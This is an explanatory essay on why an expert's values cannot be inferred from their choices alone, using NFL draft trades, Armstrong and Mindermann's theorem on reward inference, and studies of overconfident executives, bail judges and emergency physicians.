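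Massey and Thaler have a finer measure for wide receivers, whose main job is to catch passes. They valued each receiver by the yards he gained from catches, which explained 84 percent of the variation in receivers' pay. Surplus again rose sharply through the first round. But they chose receivers over quarterbacks partly because a single statistic describes a receiver's work better, so the more precise test leaves out quarterbacks, the position the elite argument depends on.

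Their comparison of trades with later wins has a similar limitation. For each team, they added up the surplus gained or lost in trades over four years, and controlled for how often the team had won in each of the previous four seasons. Including the trades raised the explained share of variation in winning records only slightly, from 9.3 to 10.1 percent. Even a large increase would not have settled whether teams wanted something else, because a team that gambles on elite players might accept fewer wins in most seasons in return for a better chance of one championship.

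Testing the effect on championships directly would be hard. There is only one champion a year, and Brill and Wyner point out that a player's effect on the chance of winning a title depends on his position and the rest of his team.

### Do teams pay less for other positions?

If managers are buying a chance at a contract that almost only quarterbacks get, they should pay very little to move up for anyone else. Brill and Wyner estimate what a first pick is worth if the team uses it on a player at another position, as a share of its worth if the team uses it on a quarterback:

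| What the manager wants | Value of the first pick for a non-quarterback, relative to a quarterback |
|---|---|
| The best average performance | about 60 percent |
| A player whose second contract exceeds 15 percent of the cap | about 10 percent |
| A player whose second contract exceeds 20 percent of the cap | about 1 percent |

These predictions differ enough that it should be possible to tell them apart. One could record which player each team chose after trading up, and compare what teams gave up for quarterbacks with what they gave up for everyone else. If the elite explanation is right, the gap should be very large. No published study seems to have done this.

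Informal evidence suggests the gap is not enormous. According to CBS Sports' *NFL Draft 2024 what past decade says about moving up*, teams traded into the top half of the first round for a quarterback only about once a year over 13 drafts. Massey and Thaler counted more than 20 trades of current picks a year in 2007 and 2008. So most trades are probably for players at other positions, yet a single price curve fits the market closely.

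Some teams have also traded up for quarterbacks at an ordinary premium. Football Perspective's *Teams Traded Up For a 1st Round QB 16 Times* covers deals from 2005 to 2017. In four of them, teams moved up within the later part of the first round and gave up 25% to 40% more value than they received, which the article calls a normal premium for moving up in that part of the draft. However, these four trades are weak evidence about the most valuable picks, where the elite explanation matters most.

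PFF's analysts disliked the Chargers' trade up from the 37th pick to the 23rd for the linebacker Kenneth Murray, a defensive player. They consider trading up for anyone but a quarterback a poor strategy. They praise teams that trade up for quarterbacks, although they also find that teams are no better at judging quarterbacks than at judging other players.

The elite explanation could account for why teams have to give up so much for early picks, even when they don't want a quarterback. If some teams will give up a great deal to draft a quarterback, every other buyer has to match that offer. But this wouldn't explain why a team that wants a linebacker agrees to match it. Perhaps that team wants an elite linebacker. That may be a reasonable goal, but it differs from the one that fits at 19.7 percent of the cap, and it would need its own threshold and test.

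Massey and Thaler estimate that the 16th pick was worth 32 percent as much as the first in trades in 1983–1992 and 46 percent as much in 2001–2008. They think teams were slowly learning that they had overvalued the top picks. If teams had wanted elite players all along and judged the odds correctly, these values would have had less reason to change, unless the odds of finding such a player changed or top picks' salaries rose. In an April 2026 talk, Massey presented an update covering more than 20 drafts. Nagin and Simmons, in *A CMU Playbook for the NFL Draft*, report that he and Thaler found progress in some areas and persistent problems in many others.

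Better data on star players could also help. In 2026 the NFL and two Carnegie Mellon researchers, Quang Nguyen and Ron Yurko, published a chart of the range of outcomes at each draft pick, including the chance of a superstar. Their companion analysis for the NFL measures players by their Madden video game ratings. A researcher could use such a scale to define "elite" before looking at any trade prices, which would avoid the main weakness of the 19.7 percent threshold.

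### Private information, ticket sales and job security

A team that trades up may know something other teams don't. Perhaps its doctors think an injury has healed, or its coaches have a plan that suits one player. Massey and Thaler compared 221 players whose teams had traded up for them with 3,409 other drafted players. After allowing for draft position, they found no reliable difference in games played, games started, Pro Bowl selections or the chance of still being in the league. The estimates slightly favoured the traded-up players, who were 2.7 percent more likely to still be in the league.

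This result is less settled than the others. Other economists who also controlled for draft position have found that these players do have more success on the field, so teams may have some useful private information. It is harder to tell whether that information justifies giving up an extra early pick, and a small advantage in performance would not be enough.

Early picks might also look bad because bad teams usually hold them. SumerSports' *Draft Curves Revisited* says that teams with better chances of winning the Super Bowl get more out of high picks. It suggests that the 2011 Atlanta Falcons were more likely to make good use of the receiver Julio Jones than the 2011 Cleveland Browns were. A strong team that trades up might therefore expect better results than the historical average. But SumerSports also notes that this doesn't necessarily make early picks worth more relative to later ones.

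A famous player might earn his team money by attracting fans. Massey and Thaler think this matters little in the NFL, where teams equally split both merchandise income and the television money that makes up most of their revenue. They tested the idea by repeating their analysis on offensive linemen, who protect the quarterback and get little attention from fans. If fan appeal were the missing benefit, surplus for these players should have followed the trade prices much more closely. Instead, it rose through the first round almost as it did for other players.

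Job security is harder to rule out, and Brill and Wyner list it among the possible explanations for the prices. If a general manager trades away the first pick and another team uses it to draft a star, everyone will know whose decision it was. If he keeps the pick and the player fails, he can at least say that most other managers would have done the same. He can therefore have a reason to keep an overpriced pick even when trading it would be better for the owner.

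This explanation works even if the manager judges the odds correctly, because he may be protecting his own career. A system that learned from his trades could infer his goals correctly and still be wrong for the owner, who does not share his fear of being fired. To test this, one could compare managers about to lose their jobs with managers who have just signed long contracts, or with owners who make the picks themselves. If they all trade the same way, job security is probably not the main cause.

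The Chart may help to keep prices high, but it is not the original cause either. Prices were already at least as steep in 1983–1992, mostly before the Chart existed.

### A checklist for other experts

The same explanations can apply to other experts. Suppose a system learns from doctors who send many patients with chest pain to hospital, and records show that most of those patients did not need to go. The table lists possible reasons for the doctors' choices and, for each, a finding that would count against it. Several could be true at once, so evidence for one does not rule out the others.

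| Possible explanation | In the case of the doctors | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The experts want to secure, or avoid, a rare and extreme outcome | They accept many needless visits to catch one heart attack | They choose the same way when that outcome is almost impossible |
| They know something that the records leave out | They can see how ill a patient looks | The cases they single out turn out no different from similar cases |
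| They benefit in another way | Their hospital earns money from each admission | The pattern is the same where nobody earns anything extra |
| They are protecting themselves | They fear a lawsuit | Experts who face no blame make the same choices |
| They are following a convention | A guideline tells them whom to send | The pattern was the same before the convention existed |
| Someone else's poor work spoils the results | The hospital treats patients too late to help them | Results are no better where the later work is good |
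| They trust weak evidence too much | They read too much into a vague symptom | Their forecasts prove as accurate as they believed |

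## Why choices alone cannot separate values from misjudgement

Experts who want a rare outcome and experts who trust weak evidence too much can make exactly the same choices. A small made-up model of scouting shows why.

An expert is deciding how much to give up for a player. She has a scouting report, s, which rates him in points above the average player. Each point of quality he later shows is worth w to her. As before, k-hat is the share of the report that she believes will turn into quality. The most she will pay is

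$$\text{price} = w \times \hat{k} \times s$$

If w is 2 and k-hat is 0.5, she expects 10 points of quality from a report of 20 and will pay up to 20. A system that observes many of her offers finds that she pays 1.0 per point of report.

The system also has records of how earlier players turned out, which show that the true reliability, k, is 0.25. It assumes that she is calibrated, meaning that her k-hat equals k, so it divides 1.0 by 0.25 and infers that w is 4, twice the correct figure. It misreads her excess trust in scouting reports as a stronger desire for good players.

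Other pairs of numbers fit her offers just as well:

| Value of a point of quality (w) | Share of the report she believes in (k-hat) | Price per point of report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.0 |

These three experts would all make the same offer for any given player. We can therefore learn only the product of w and k-hat from an expert's offers, and observing more offers only makes the estimate of that product more precise.

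Economists have the same problem when they infer people's preferences from their choices. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, points out that observed choices can be consistent with many combinations of preferences and expectations. Beliefs are also hard to recover, and *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats an agent's model of the world as only partly determined by its behaviour. Ordinary people seem to understand this, since they gave a range of explanations when Evans and colleagues showed them a few actions and asked them to explain what they saw.

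### Any goal can fit any behaviour

The scouting model has only two unknown numbers. Armstrong and Mindermann prove a much more general result, in which the reward function R and the planner p can take any form. They call a person's behaviour a policy, π, which specifies what the person would do in every situation. They also give the observer perfect knowledge of this policy, so there is nothing left to learn from watching. A pair of p and R is compatible with the policy if

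$$p(R) = \pi$$

Armstrong and Mindermann show that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner would produce π from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces π. An observer therefore cannot rule out any reward function by watching behaviour alone. The observer also cannot rule out a theory of someone's biases, as long as some goal would lead a person with those biases to behave in the observed way.

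Some ambiguity of this kind is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change how the person ranks the options. Other ambiguity goes away once the observer sees a perfectly rational person act in enough different environments, but if the person might be irrational, even seeing many environments may not be enough. In the scouting model, the system doubles the value of player quality but not the value of what the expert gives up for it, so it would make trades that she should refuse.

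Armstrong and Mindermann describe three extreme pairs that fit any policy. Here they are for a general manager who keeps trading up in the draft:

| Pair | What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | Nothing at all | He would make the same trades whatever he wanted |
| Greedy planner, reward for following the policy | To do exactly what he does | He always takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
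| Anti-greedy planner, negative of that reward | To avoid doing exactly what he does | He always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

These are terrible explanations of a general manager, but they predict his trades perfectly.

A system that can't rule out any reward function could do badly whatever it does. Armstrong and Mindermann measure this with regret, which is the best reward that any policy could have earned minus the reward that the system's policy earns. They apply a bound that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for systems that observe a corrupted version of their reward:

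$$\max_{R}\ \text{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{2}\ \max_{\pi',\,R}\ \text{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

The left side is the most regret the system's policy π could have under any reward function. The right side is half the most regret any policy could have under any reward function. So for every policy, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the worst possible.

A single choice between two options shows where the half comes from. Suppose one option is worth 1 and the other −1, but the system can't tell which is which. If it picks one, its regret could be 2, the largest possible. If it tosses a coin, it earns 0 on average, so its expected regret is 1. This is half the maximum and the lowest regret it can guarantee.

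This is a worst-case bound, and it does not show that the worst case is likely. It also depends on treating every reward function as possible. A system with even a little information about what people want can do better.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Many theories often fit the same data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. One might hope that a system could infer goals the same way, since a manager who wants to win and has a few biases sounds like a simpler explanation than one who hates all his own decisions.

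Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. By this measure, the three extreme pairs are among the simplest compatible pairs. Any compatible pair contains enough information to produce the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy, and each extreme pair takes only a few short steps to build from the policy. To build the first, for example, one writes down the policy, adds a planner that follows it, and sets the reward to zero.

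A realistic pair also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how bad each one is. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of these people's goals and biases would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) expresses the idea with entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

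$$H(R, p) > H(\pi)$$

An observer who knew everything about the policy would still be uncertain about the pair.

This part of the argument is less secure than the theorem about compatible pairs. A pair can contain more information than the policy and still be part of the shortest program that produces the policy. People's goals and biases cause their behaviour, so the shortest program that reproduces the behaviour may contain them. A conference reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper objected that they had assumed, without justification, that a realistic pair is more complex than the policy. The reviewer later found their explanation convincing, but the final paper calls the claim a conjecture.

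Another of their results doesn't need the conjecture. Take the true pair and reverse the sign of the reward, so that the manager wants to lose. Then reverse the planner too, so that it treats every reward as its opposite. The two changes cancel out and the behaviour stays the same:

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

The reversed pair needs only a couple of extra minus signs, so it is almost as simple as the true one. Always choosing the shortest program might still select the true pair, but only by a few symbols, and the result could depend on the programming language. Measures of simplicity that also count running time have the same problem with the extreme pairs.

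The same argument against relying on simplicity could be made in physics, but it would matter less there. A physicist could move all the complexity from the starting conditions of the universe into its laws, or the other way around, and use either version if both make the same predictions in every possible experiment. But a system that learns values has to act on the reward, and here two pairs that make identical predictions lead to opposite actions.

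In the scouting model, a preference for simpler explanations can even lead the system to the wrong answer. The system already knows that k is 0.25. If it assumes that the expert is calibrated, it only has to estimate w, whereas allowing for overconfidence means estimating k-hat as well. Both explanations fit her offers perfectly, so the system would choose the simpler one and infer that w is 4.

### What a normative assumption adds

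To choose between pairs of values and misjudgements that fit the same choices, a system needs a normative assumption about what counts as a goal and what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that facts about what is can never, by themselves, establish what ought to be. Here the facts are what the person does, and the system has to determine what it ought to pursue on that person's behalf.

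The gap shows up in the calculation that a system would use to learn from behaviour. To find the probability of a policy given a reward function, it has to average over all the planners that the person might have:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p)$$

P(p) is the probability the system assigns to each planner before it observes any behaviour, and the calculation requires it. Suppose the system assigns equal probability to a k-hat of 0.25 and 0.5, and has no other reason to favour a w of 4 or 2. It will assign equal probability to 4 and 2 after one offer from the expert, and will still do so after a million.

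If the system assumes that k-hat is 0.5, it can infer that w is 2. Part of this assumption is factual, because the expert does believe in some share of the report. But the system must also assume that she cares about quality and that her extra trust in the reports is an error. Otherwise, it could conclude from the same offers that she simply enjoys acquiring players with good reports, even if they turn out badly.

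*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts Armstrong and Mindermann's result and concludes that any method using behaviour alone must rely on strong assumptions about how rewards lead to behaviour. One such assumption is Boltzmann rationality, which treats whatever a person does most often as what that person values most. These assumptions are easy to overlook in methods that already work well.

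Even if we assume that people are perfectly rational, their choices alone are not enough to reveal their values. *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2007) describes a person who always shares with others when she can. She may be glad of the chance to give, or she may give only because refusing would make her feel guilty, and wish she didn't have the option. She makes the best choice available to her in both cases, but more chances to share would make her happier only in the first.

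People make judgements like these about one another all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. But they also cite a study that found systematic differences in how Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour. In another study, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. A developer who builds in one group's view of what counts as a mistake may therefore be overruling someone else's.

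One way to separate values from mistakes is to let people identify their own mistakes. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people which rules of rational choice they wanted their decisions to follow, then had them choose between lotteries. Participants whose choices broke those rules could reconsider, and many revised their choices to fit. This suggests a reasonable normative assumption, that a choice is a mistake if the person would take it back after seeing that it breaks a rule they accept.

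However, this test would probably miss overconfidence. The expert in the scouting model always pays in proportion to the quality she expects, so she is perfectly consistent and would see nothing to revise. Her only error is in judging how informative the reports are.

### A biased user in a different world

People can also misjudge what happens after they choose. Biechy, Li and colleagues prove in *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) that an observer who sees only someone's actions may be unable to tell whether the person misperceives the results or lives in a world where the results are different.

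Consider a diner who keeps choosing between several restaurants. Each meal is good or bad, and she gradually learns how often each restaurant serves a good one. But she makes excuses for bad meals, and remembers 40 percent of them as good. If a restaurant really serves good meals half the time, the rate she experiences is

$$0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.7$$

The general formula is

$$\nu = u\mu + v(1-\mu)$$

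where μ is the true success rate and ν is the apparent one. The chance that she sees a success as a success is u, which is 1 here, and the chance that she sees a failure as a success is v, which is 0.4.

An unbiased diner could live in another town, where the matching restaurant really does serve good meals 70 percent of the time. Biechy and colleagues assume that both diners start with the same beliefs and choose by Thompson sampling, which means that before each meal, a diner draws one plausible success rate for each restaurant from her current beliefs and goes to the restaurant with the highest draw.

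The proof compares the two diners one meal at a time. They start with the same beliefs, so they have the same chance of choosing each restaurant. Whichever one they choose, they have the same chance of recording a good meal, because one diner's bias has the same effect as the other's better restaurant. They then update their beliefs in the same way, so their next choices have the same probabilities too. Repeating these steps shows that a sequence of choices of any length is equally likely for both diners.

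An observer who sees only where the diners eat therefore can't do better than guessing which one is biased. An observer who starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that a diner is biased will still think so after any number of meals. Biechy and colleagues also checked this by simulating 10,000 users of each type, with histories of up to 800 choices. Standard machine learning classifiers and an estimate of the best possible rule all identified the biased users with about 50 percent accuracy.

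The bias does not always lead to bad choices. If another restaurant serves good meals 60 percent of the time and the diner makes the same excuses for it, its apparent rate is 76 percent. She will still tend to find the better restaurant, though the gap has shrunk from 10 points to 6. But the proof applies to each restaurant separately, so it should also hold if she makes excuses only for her favourite. The worse restaurant then appears to serve good meals 70 percent of the time and the better one 60 percent, so she will tend to settle on the worse one. Something similar could happen to a team that blames injuries when its early picks fail but not when its later picks do.

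The theorem covers only a fixed bias, one that does not depend on what the person already believes. Confirmation bias varies with belief, because people dismiss disappointing results more readily when they are already confident. In one of Biechy and colleagues' simulations, users with this kind of bias lost 17 times as much reward as unbiased users over 1,000 choices, because many of them got stuck on a poor option. It is still unknown whether an observer could detect that bias by passively watching users' actions.

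The theorem also assumes that the observer doesn't see outcomes. In the simulations, an observer who did see them could learn which users were biased. Anyone can look up how drafted players turned out, so a system could check whether early picks succeed as often as teams seem to think. But it would still have to know what the teams count as success. If a manager cares only about finding a star, a record of which players became dependable starters does not show whether he has misjudged the odds of finding one.

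### Are the alternatives too absurd to matter?

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is so general because it allows planners that no human has, such as one that would make a general manager hate all his own decisions. If a system considered only realistic planners, it might still find the right goal.

Choices alone can sometimes separate values from misjudgement. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) considers people who make yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty and must trade one type of mistake against another. In this narrower model, an observer can determine exactly how they make that trade-off, even if they do not always decide optimally. Greater uncertainty makes their preferences easier to identify.

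Mild assumptions can also be enough to expose a mistake. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), Kőszegi and Rabin describe a person who has seen a fair coin land heads several times in a row. She bets on tails, even though a bet on heads would pay more. If we assume only that she likes money equally whichever way the coin lands, we can infer from her bet that she thinks tails is more likely. One could suppose that she enjoys losing money on tails after a run of heads, but Kőszegi and Rabin reasonably call such preferences "wacky." Once we know about her mistake, we can also learn what she likes. If she arranges to get blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads, she probably prefers blueberries.

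No equally safe assumption is available for the draft. Everyone can agree that a dollar is worth the same whether the coin lands heads or tails, but people disagree about how much more a star is worth than a good player, which is what the system is meant to learn. The managers' choices could mean that they trust their scouts too much or that they will give up a lot for a chance at a star. Ordinary people could fit either explanation, so ruling out absurd planners eliminates neither.

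Armstrong and Mindermann give an example of a choice with two ordinary explanations that imply opposite goals. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob holds two particular cards. Bob has been playing confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money and think he is unlikely to hold those cards. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he holds them. A system that saw only the call could not tell whether to help her win or lose.

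In practice, one could learn more by watching Alice when she knows what cards Bob has. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people who draw conclusions from such evidence already make many normative assumptions about her.

Medical decisions can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose a doctor sends patients with chest pain to hospital whenever their true risk of a heart attack is at least 2 percent. If she judges the risk correctly, her decisions imply that she considers missing a heart attack 49 times as bad as sending someone unnecessarily (98 divided by 2). But if she mistakes a 2 percent risk for 10 percent, the same decisions imply that she considers it only 9 times as bad, and a sensible doctor could hold either view.

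A weaker assumption can at least narrow the range. In the scouting model, we could assume only that the expert is not underconfident, which fits Moore and Healy's finding that people are rarely less certain than they should be. Her k-hat must then be at least 0.25, and at most 1 if she doesn't expect players to exceed their reports. Since she pays 1.0 per point of report, w must be between 1 and 4. The system's original answer of 4 is the highest value in that range, and it is correct only if she isn't overconfident at all.

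## Evidence that can reveal overconfidence

The expert in the scouting model pays 1.0 per point of report, but her offers alone cannot show whether she values quality highly or trusts weak reports too much. Other evidence can distinguish the two. Some of it already exists in old scouting reports and players' careers, and the rest must be gathered by asking experts questions or changing their circumstances.

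### Comparing ratings with results

To estimate k, the reliability of the ratings, a researcher collects ratings that experts wrote down before they knew the results. The researcher then matches each rating to how the player turned out, on the same scale, and fits a straight line:

$$\text{result} = a + k \times \text{rating} + \text{error}$$

Here a is a constant, and the standard estimate of the slope is

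$$k = \frac{\text{Cov}(\text{rating}, \text{result})}{\text{Var}(\text{rating})}$$

The covariance in the numerator measures how much ratings and results rise and fall together, and the variance in the denominator measures how much the ratings differ from one another. If players rated 40 points apart turn out to be 10 points apart on average, k is 0.25.

This takes a fair amount of data. Suppose each report is the player's true quality plus random noise, and k is 0.25. With 100 players, the 95 percent confidence interval for k runs from about 0.17 to 0.33. An expert whose k-hat is 0.5 could then be trusting her reports anywhere from 1.5 to 3 times as much as she should. That is enough to show that she is overconfident, but not by how much. Estimating k separately for first overall picks with the same number of players would take a century of drafts, because each draft has only one.

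Random errors in measuring results make the estimate less precise without biasing it. Errors that depend on the rating are worse because they can bias it. For example, if coaches give highly rated players more chances to play, counting games started will make the ratings look more reliable than they are and hide some of the overconfidence.

Massey and Thaler compared scouts' ratings with players' results and report the outcome in a footnote, without figures. Scouts predicted exceptional professional careers too often. Among the players they expected to be superstars, ratings had no relation to performance. This second result is weaker evidence against the scouts than it seems, because players in such a select group have similar ratings, so any relation would be hard to detect.

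### When only the chosen have results

Employers usually learn how well people perform only if they hire them, and doctors usually learn whether patients have a disease only if they test them for it. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, point out that untested patients may differ from tested ones in ways that the records do not show.

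The missing results can make a sensible expert look overconfident. Suppose a firm rates half its applicants 20 points above average and half 20 points below. If it hired them all, the first group would turn out 5 points above average and the second 5 points below, so k is 0.25. In fact, it hires everyone with a high rating but only those with low ratings who do very well in an interview, and these people turn out to be average. Among the people hired, a 40-point difference in ratings now corresponds to a 5-point difference in results, which gives a k of 0.125. A recruiter who gave the ratings the correct weight would therefore seem to give them twice as much weight as she should.

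The line has the wrong slope because the interview affected who was hired but wasn't recorded in the data. If the firm had hired on ratings alone, the slope would have been roughly right even without the rejected applicants.

The draft largely avoids this problem, because when a team passes on a player, another team usually takes him, and everyone can watch how he plays. Massey and Thaler note that sport is one of the few fields in which employers can easily follow the people they did not hire. Even undrafted players can sign with any team. The records are still imperfect, because some undrafted players never play professionally and a player's results depend partly on the team that chose him.

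### Choices among items of known quality

To find w, the value the expert places on a point of quality, a researcher can look at what she pays when there is nothing to predict. If q is the quality of a player whom everyone has already seen perform, measured in points above average, then

$$\text{price} = w \times q$$

She does not need a scouting report, so her k-hat drops out. If she will pay up to 20 for a player who is 10 points better than average, w is 2. The closest thing to this choice in the NFL is signing a veteran.

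Veterans' pay is an imperfect substitute for this experiment because it reflects what several teams were willing to offer, while a system that learns from one manager has to estimate what that manager wants. His w may also change with player quality, as it would if he mainly wanted a superstar, a possibility Brill and Wyner raise. The researcher would therefore need to see him choose among players at every level, including the few best.

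Choices between sure things also don't show how he feels about risk. To learn that, a researcher could offer him gambles with stated odds, such as a choice between a dependable starter and a 10 percent chance of a superstar. If he takes the gamble, he wants a superstar enough to accept those odds. If he turns it down but uses draft picks on similar gambles, where he has to judge the odds himself, he is probably misjudging them. These choices would be hypothetical, however, and people may be bolder when nothing is at stake.

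### Solving the scouting model

The scouting model now has enough evidence for a solution. The expert's choices among players of known quality give a w of 2. Her offers for players she knows only from reports give the product of w and k-hat, which is 1.0, so

$$\hat{k} = \frac{1.0}{2} = 0.5$$

Earlier players' results give a k of 0.25, so she gives the reports twice as much weight as the results justify. For a player with a report of 20, she offers up to 20, while someone with her values and accurate beliefs would offer at most 10.

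The weakest step is assuming that w is the same for both kinds of choice. A team can expect to keep a young player longer than a veteran, so she may value a point of quality at 4 in a young player and at 2 in an older one. Her k-hat would then be 1.0 divided by 4, or 0.25, and she would not be overconfident. Any error in w causes an error in k-hat, so it helps to also estimate k-hat in a way that does not use prices.

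### Asking experts for forecasts

The simplest second way is to ask the expert to forecast how good each player will be. A researcher can then fit a line to her forecasts instead of the results, and the slope is k-hat. If she reads a report that rates a player at 20 and forecasts 10, her k-hat is 0.5, regardless of what she would pay for him.

The researcher can also ask an expert for ranges that she is 80 percent sure contain the result. If she is well calibrated, about 80 percent of results should fall inside them. In the scouting model with normally distributed quality and noise, an expert with a k-hat of 0.5 and a true k of 0.25 would give ranges that contain only about 64 percent of results, because her forecasts stray too far from the average and she underestimates how wrong they could be.

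Ben-David, Graham and Harvey scored real experts this way in *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013). Every quarter from June 2001 to March 2011, they surveyed senior financial executives at American companies, most of them chief financial officers. Each executive forecast the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large companies' shares. The executives also gave a low figure, with a 1-in-10 chance that the return would be lower, and a high figure, with a 1-in-10 chance that it would be higher. The range between the two figures is an 80 percent range.

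Across 40 surveys and 13,346 forecasts, the actual return fell inside the executive's range only about 36 percent of the time. The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide. Judging by returns since 1950, it should have been about 42 points wide, and only 3.4 percent of executives gave a range that wide.

The design separates overprecision from optimism. Returns fell below the executives' ranges 30.5 percent of the time and above them 33.2 percent. If the executives had only been too hopeful, returns would have fallen below the ranges much more often than above. Ben-David and colleagues also checked whether the executives were bad with numbers by asking how many years 1 dollar would take to become 1 million if it doubled every year. Slightly over half came within a year of the correct answer of 20, and those who were further off did not give noticeably narrower ranges.

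Executives in the same survey were all predicting the same return, so the 13,346 forecasts are weaker evidence than that many independent forecasts would be. The period also included a financial crisis, but even in the calm years from 2003 to 2006, the ranges contained only 59 percent of returns. After allowing for the overlap between surveys, the researchers estimated the standard error of the 36 percent figure at about 8 points, far too small to explain the 44-point shortfall. A study of Japanese chief executives found nearly the same coverage.

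Usually only 5 to 8 percent of the executives invited replied. Ben-David and colleagues found no sign that overconfident executives were more likely to reply. The sample overrepresented large companies, whose executives were slightly better calibrated.

A narrow range is not the same as a high k-hat, however. An executive could ignore all the news, forecast the historical average every year and still give a range that is much too narrow. The survey is good evidence that experienced people can be far too sure of themselves, but estimating k-hat requires knowing how much those people's forecasts move when the evidence changes.

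Stated forecasts also help only if experts act on them. Executives who forecast narrow ranges for the stock market also gave narrow ranges for their own companies' projects, and their companies tended to invest and borrow more. This suggests that the executives' survey answers reflected beliefs they used at work, although Ben-David and colleagues could not show that overconfidence caused the spending. In a draft room, a scout might exaggerate his forecast to persuade the team to choose his favourite. Asking for forecasts privately and scoring them later would reduce this temptation.

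### Could any values explain the choices?

*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2021) offers a way to test for mistakes when a researcher can't measure an expert's values. The test is whether any reasonable values, combined with accurate beliefs, could have produced the expert's choices.

The main example is bail in New York City. A judge decides whether to release or detain a defendant before trial, and is supposed to consider only the risk that he will fail to appear in court. A judge who detains many people may think missed court dates are very serious, or she may overestimate how often they happen. She may also have noticed something in the courtroom that is not in the records.

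With accurate beliefs, she would release people whose risk is below some cutoff and detain people whose risk is above it. Her values determine the cutoff. Whatever it is, no group of people she releases should have a higher average risk than a group she detains:

$$\max_g F_{\text{released}}(g) \;\leq\; \min_g \overline{F}_{\text{detained}}(g)$$

Each group g is a set of defendants with similar records. F_released(g) is the share of its released defendants who failed to appear. Nobody knows how many detained defendants would have failed to appear, so the right-hand side uses the highest possible share, written with a bar. If a judge breaks this rule, she has released riskier people while detaining safer ones. A stricter or more lenient cutoff can't explain that, and neither can private information, because the rule already compares averages over everyone she released or detained.

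Rambachan proves that the test needs two further assumptions, because without either one, any pattern of decisions would pass. If every fact about a defendant could affect the judge's values, she could have a different cutoff for every kind of person. The researcher therefore has to assume that some facts affect only her beliefs, which economists call an exclusion restriction. For example, the researcher may allow that a judge is harsher towards young defendants because of their age, but assume that a history of missed court dates matters to her only as a sign of risk. The researcher also needs an upper limit on how many detained defendants would have failed to appear if released. Without one, the judge could have known exactly who would fail to appear and detained only them.

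Comparing judges can provide that limit, because the city assigns them to cases more or less at random. Suppose a strict judge sees 100 low-risk defendants. She releases 60, of whom 3 fail to appear, and detains 40. A lenient judge sees 100 similar defendants and releases 95, of whom 7 fail to appear. Even if all 5 people he detained would have failed to appear, the total would be 12 in 100. So at most 9 of the 40 people the strict judge detained, or 22.5 percent, would have failed to appear. If she also released a high-risk group in which 40 percent failed to appear, no cutoff can explain her decisions.

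Rambachan tested the 25 judges who heard the most cases between 2008 and 2013, over 243,000 cases in all. A machine learning model, trained on other judges' cases, sorted defendants into ten levels of risk. At least 20 percent of the judges broke the rule, even when the test allowed their values to depend on the defendant's race and age. At least 32 percent broke it when their values could depend on race and on whether the charge was a felony. Passing the test does not prove that a judge's beliefs were accurate.

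Where the data were clear enough to show the direction of the judges' errors, the judges saw too little difference between the safest and the riskiest defendants, which is the opposite of a scout's mistake. In the scouting model, this means their k-hat was too low. A system that assumed all experts overreact to evidence and shrank these judges' estimates towards the average would have made their errors worse.

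Failing the test could also mean that the exclusion restriction is wrong. A judge may be lenient towards some defendants for reasons unrelated to risk but correlated with a long record. Rambachan eased one such concern by repeating the test with new arrests counted alongside missed court dates and finding similar results.

A test like this would probably not settle the argument about the draft, because a manager with accurate beliefs who cared only about superstars might give up almost anything for the earliest picks. To rule that out, a researcher would first have to set a limit on how much more the manager could value a superstar than a good player. The researcher could estimate that limit from choices among players of known quality.

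### Doctors who test too much and too little

Mistakes in both directions are especially hard to explain by the experts' values. Fear of missing a heart attack, or payment for each test, could lead doctors to test too many patients, but neither would explain why they also leave the patients at highest risk untested.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, looked for both kinds of mistake in 246,265 emergency visits to a leading American hospital. They trained a model to predict which patients would turn out to have a blocked artery if tested, using only information available when the patient arrived. They used the model to pick out groups of patients whom doctors might have misjudged, then looked at what happened to the patients to decide whether the doctors had in fact done so.

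Many tests did little good. An estimated 62 percent of them cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved. The cost was about $1.35 million per year of life saved in the fifth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, compared with $46,000 in the fifth with the highest.

It was harder to show that doctors tested too little, because untested patients have no test results. Taking the model's predictions for these patients at face value would have been a serious mistake. In the data set aside for checking, doctors had found 266 blockages, and the predictions implied that testing the high-risk patients they had skipped would find another 2,738, an implausibly large number. Doctors had information that the model lacked, such as electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. When the researchers added these recordings for patients who had them, the predicted risk fell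 for every one of the highest-risk untested patients.

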